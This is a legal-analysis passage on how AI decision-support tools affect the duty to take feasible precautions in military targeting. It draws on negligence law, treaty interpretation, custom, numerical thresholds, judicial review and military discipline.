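The main objection to judging officers against their peers is that all the peers may be negligent. US civil law has a famous example. In March 1928, the tug T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners could point out that most tug companies did not supply radios.

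A federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must make the final decision because some precautions are "so imperative" that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

A court could reason in the same way about a targeting cell. If a recent satellite image was available within a minute and would have shown children at a site, the cell should not be excused just because other units didn't check such images either. The ruling could also be used against an army that avoids AI, since leaving a reliable tool for spotting civilians switched off is similar to refusing to buy a radio.

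But the analogy fits war badly in several ways. The tug owners faced damages they could insure against, while a war-crimes court can send an officer to prison and usually needs to find more than negligence. A radio was cheap and did not endanger the crew, but waiting for another image may give an enemy launcher time to fire. An enemy can also exploit a precaution, for example by parking launchers beside schools once it learns that the other side won't fire there. And businesses that lost barges and coal could find out what equipment the tugs carried, but the family of someone killed in a strike will seldom learn what software the unit used.

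The comparison fits the state better than it fits an officer with ninety seconds to decide, because the state, like the tug owners, chose the equipment in advance and could have paid for something better.

### Tools that raise or lower the duty

New technology has made the law of targeting stricter before. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), explains that just after the Second World War, when air forces could not confine a bomb's effects to its target, states made little progress on precise rules for bombing. The detailed rules of the 1977 Protocol became workable because weapons had become more accurate.

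AI could have a similar effect on verification. Suppose new software cuts the time an analyst needs to find and compare recent pictures of a building from forty minutes to two. A commander who could previously defend skipping the comparison will now find that harder. The change affects only forces that have the software because, as Nasu stresses, the same rule can require different things of armies with different resources. This gives an army a small reason not to buy the software, although its duty of constant care counts against deliberately staying ignorant.

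Software can also make an old check seem impractical by increasing the number of nominations. For example, twenty analysts with 160 working hours a day between them could spend up to 48 minutes on each of 200 nominations, which is ample time for a thirty-minute check. If software raises the number of nominations to 2,000, they have less than five minutes for each, and thirty-minute checks on all of them would take 1,000 hours. A commander can then say truthfully that there is no time to do the check for every target, even though it takes no longer than before.

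That is a good excuse only if the unit has to act on all 2,000 nominations at once. At thirty minutes each, it could still check 320 a day, more than it handled before it had the software. A court could therefore ask why the others could not wait.

The loss of a skill is harder to reverse. Suppose an army replaces its linguists with software that translates intercepted calls. Five years later, an analyst doubts a translation, but nobody in the unit can understand the recording, so checking it that night really is impracticable. The state may have breached its duty of constant care when it let the linguists go, but a court would have trouble connecting that decision to one mistaken strike.

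### Treaty interpretation and custom

State practice can also affect the law directly. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take into account later practice in applying a treaty if it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. For example, if the parties to Additional Protocol I openly treated a thirty-second look at a screen as "everything feasible" and all accepted this reading, a court could interpret Article 57 the same way.

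This is unlikely to happen soon. Only the parties' practice counts for this purpose, and most of the public evidence on AI targeting concerns the United States and Israel, which are not parties. The more than 170 states that are parties can't agree to a practice they know nothing about. Interpreters may also consider practice that falls short of full agreement, but it carries less weight.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The practice must be widespread and consistent, and states must follow it because they believe the law requires or allows it, not merely because it is convenient. Most armies paint their vehicles in dull colours, for example, but they do it to hide them rather than because they think the law demands it.

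Careful habits do not easily become binding, because states must also accept them as legally required. The US military, for example, describes some of its precautions as policy that goes beyond the law, so it could take them for decades without creating a legal duty to do so.

Careless habits have a similar difficulty, because states seldom claim that the law permits them. For example, when officers described checking only that a target was male, the Israeli military denied most of their account and pointed to its stricter procedures. It did not argue that such checks were enough. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its apparent breach by citing exceptions within that rule. Denying the facts probably has much the same effect, since it implies that the alleged conduct would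 have been wrong.

States' official positions also differ on how much doubt they will accept before an attack. Nasu contrasts Britain's manual, which gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", with Norway's, which weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

According to Bode, the practices she studies, mainly drone strikes and the operation of air defences, have not become custom because they are not uniform or widespread, some are hidden from the public, and states do not consistently say that they believe a particular rule applies. The same reasons apply to AI decision support, where forces use different systems, publish little about how they check outputs, and rarely explain their practice in legal terms.

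Such habits can still weaken the law. In Bode's view, they may gradually change how people understand its core rules. Or the rules may keep their accepted meaning but matter less because armed forces follow different standards in practice. The second possibility is closer to the accounts from Gaza, in which officers described checks far weaker than those the military says it requires. But the first could happen without any new custom if judges let common practice influence what they consider reasonable or feasible.

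### Numbers in place of judgement

Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects software to change the law in another way. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, he argues that a commander can apply a vague term such as "doubt" without defining it, but developers have to give a program a numerical value, which they might set at 90 percent certainty. Officers would get used to that figure and might apply it even to targets found without AI, since a single standard is simpler for the whole organisation. Allies that operate together could then adopt the same figure. The treaties would not change, but a statistical threshold would replace the judgement of a reasonable commander.

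US forces already use a standard method with five levels of analysis to estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure, though a commander still decides whether the harm is acceptable. Vestner recognises that states may refuse to agree on common figures because vague rules leave them more freedom.

The prediction is plausible for factual questions, but a precise standard is not always objective. According to B., officers in Gaza lowered the numerical threshold for treating someone as a militant on days when they had fewer targets than commanders wanted.

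A fixed percentage can also leave out how many lives a precaution might save. Vestner suggests that a force might class a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20 percent chance of preventing civilian harm and would seriously hamper the operation. Suppose one precaution has a 10 percent chance of saving a hundred people, and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one. On average, the first saves ten lives and the second saves half a life, but the 20 percent cut-off would count against only the first.

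Reviewers can examine a written threshold in a way they can't examine an officer's hunch. They can ask, for example, who chose 80 percent instead of 90 and what evidence supported the choice.

### Law in operations and law in court

A court can correct poor practice only if cases reach it. Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, distinguishes between the operational and the adjudicative application of the law. Armed forces apply the law operationally by training and supervising people to act lawfully by habit. Outside reviewers, such as tribunals and fact-finding missions, apply it adjudicatively when they decide afterwards whether someone broke it.

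Targeting rules and criminal law can lead to different answers about the same target. An analyst who doubts whether a man is a fighter must do what is feasible to find out, and under Additional Protocol I must presume he is a civilian if the doubt remains. In a criminal trial, doubt about the man's status helps the accused, as the Galić judgment shows. An analyst may therefore have been wrong to approve a target even though no court would convict anyone for the attack.

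Nasu describes outside reviews as a growing practice but doesn't say how many there have been. The obstacles he lists suggest that few individual strikes will ever be reviewed. Criminal courts need proof beyond reasonable doubt. States keep targeting intelligence secret, and an attack often destroys the evidence of how the enemy was using a building. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could order states to produce information, but most international courts depend on states to cooperate. Many states are also reluctant to accept compulsory settlement of wartime disputes. In a large war with hundreds of sorties a day, reviewers could not reconstruct every decision even if states cooperated.

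The use of AI adds to these difficulties, and Nasu expects technical errors to remain outside the scope of adjudication. One of his own examples suggests this is too pessimistic for claims against states. In 1998 Eritrea sent four sorties against the airfield at Mekele in Ethiopia, and two of them dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood. A claims commission could not establish the cause, which might have been a computer-programming error or bad targeting data. It declined to find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, but it did find "a lack of essential care", made worse by Eritrea's failure to prevent a recurrence. A commission could reason the same way about a faulty AI model without knowing exactly why it failed.

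Nasu is more critical of a Dutch civil judgment on the 2007 bombing of a walled residential compound near Chora, Afghanistan. In 2022 the court in The Hague found that a reasonable commander would not have had enough information to class the compound as a military objective. Nasu objects that rulings like this shift the burden of proof to the armed force. When reviewers lack the expertise or information to reach objective findings, he wants them to defer to military judgement.

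Reviewers have reason to be cautious, because knowing the outcome affects people's judgement. In a study that Tobia and colleagues describe, mock jurors assessed how therapists had handled a potentially dangerous patient. Of those who learned that the patient had become violent, 24 percent found the therapist negligent, compared with 9 percent of those who did not learn the outcome.

But if only the armed force knows what its software displayed, too much deference rewards it for keeping poor records. Nasu recommends a more promising alternative, in which reviewers look for repeated errors that a force failed to correct. These can show poor precautions even when a single mistake proves little. This approach suits AI well because a faulty model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

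Nasu also warns reviewers not to treat the more elaborate precautions that some forces adopt voluntarily as the legal standard for everyone. This advice is fair to poorer armies and avoids penalising a force for doing more than the law requires. But a tribunal that followed it strictly would seldom find, as Hand did, that a whole profession's ordinary practice was not good enough.

### From law back to practice

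Few strikes reach a court, so the law affects most targeting decisions through people inside the armed force. For example, the Political Declaration on military AI asks personnel to exercise "appropriate care." West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, points out that this is not a term in the law of armed conflict. She interprets it to mean that commanders and operators consciously decide whether to use a system in a particular situation, and that they must know how it works, have trained on it, understand the target and its surroundings, and take their legal duties into account. She argues that this matches what the law and the military profession already expect of unit commanders. A phrase from a non-binding declaration therefore gets much of its meaning from binding law, and instructors can build a course around it.

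Legal advisers do similar work on a smaller scale. Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders, and many forces include them in targeting. An adviser might tell a targeting cell that "everything feasible" means opening an image less than a day old whenever one exists. After a few months, analysts may do this without thinking about Article 57 and teach it to newcomers as ordinary good work. Poor advice can spread in the same way. If an adviser regularly approves targets in thirty seconds, analysts may conclude that the law requires no more than a brief review.

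Rules of engagement have more force because they are orders. A commander can use them to demand more than the law does, for example by requiring two independent sources before any attack on a home. Vestner thinks rules of engagement, doctrine and tactical directives are the best place to require greater certainty for targets that AI suggests. Commanders can also relax such requirements quickly, as the Israeli army did with Lavender, according to The Washington Post. Most rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders may not learn of such a change for months.

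Weapons reviews take place before a system is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. If a state reviews such software anyway, the reviewers can attach conditions, such as allowing analysts to use it for vehicles but not for people, or only in clear weather. These conditions will affect practice only if the analysts learn about them, through training or a warning on the screen.

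West argues that commanders need predictability, training and discipline before they can rely on an AI system for which they bear legal responsibility. Militaries can discipline service members even for conduct that is not a war crime. In October 2015, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held compound and attacked it, killing 42 people. US Central Command blamed human errors and equipment failures and concluded that the attack was not a war crime, but it announced administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 service members.

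An armed force does not have to wait for such a disaster to enforce its checks. US military law makes neglecting a duty an offence, so a commander who has ordered analysts to open a second image can punish one who skips it, even if the target really was a launcher. If supervisors act only when civilians die, analysts will learn that they can usually skip the check without consequences.
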